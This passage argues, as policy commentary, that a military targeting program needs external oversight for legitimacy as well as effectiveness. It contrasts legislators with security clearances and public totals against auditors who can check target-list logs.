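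The other reason for external oversight is legitimacy, which would matter even if outsiders never found an error that internal reviewers had missed. Voters can't judge a program they aren't allowed to know about, and the people it might kill usually live in another country and can't vote in the one that uses it. Defenders of internal oversight therefore can't settle the question by replying that an elected government already controls the military. Oversight by legislators with security clearances, along with honest public totals, might satisfy someone who cares mainly about legitimacy, but a reader more concerned with effectiveness would want auditors who can open the logs and check whether a person on the target list was a fighter.
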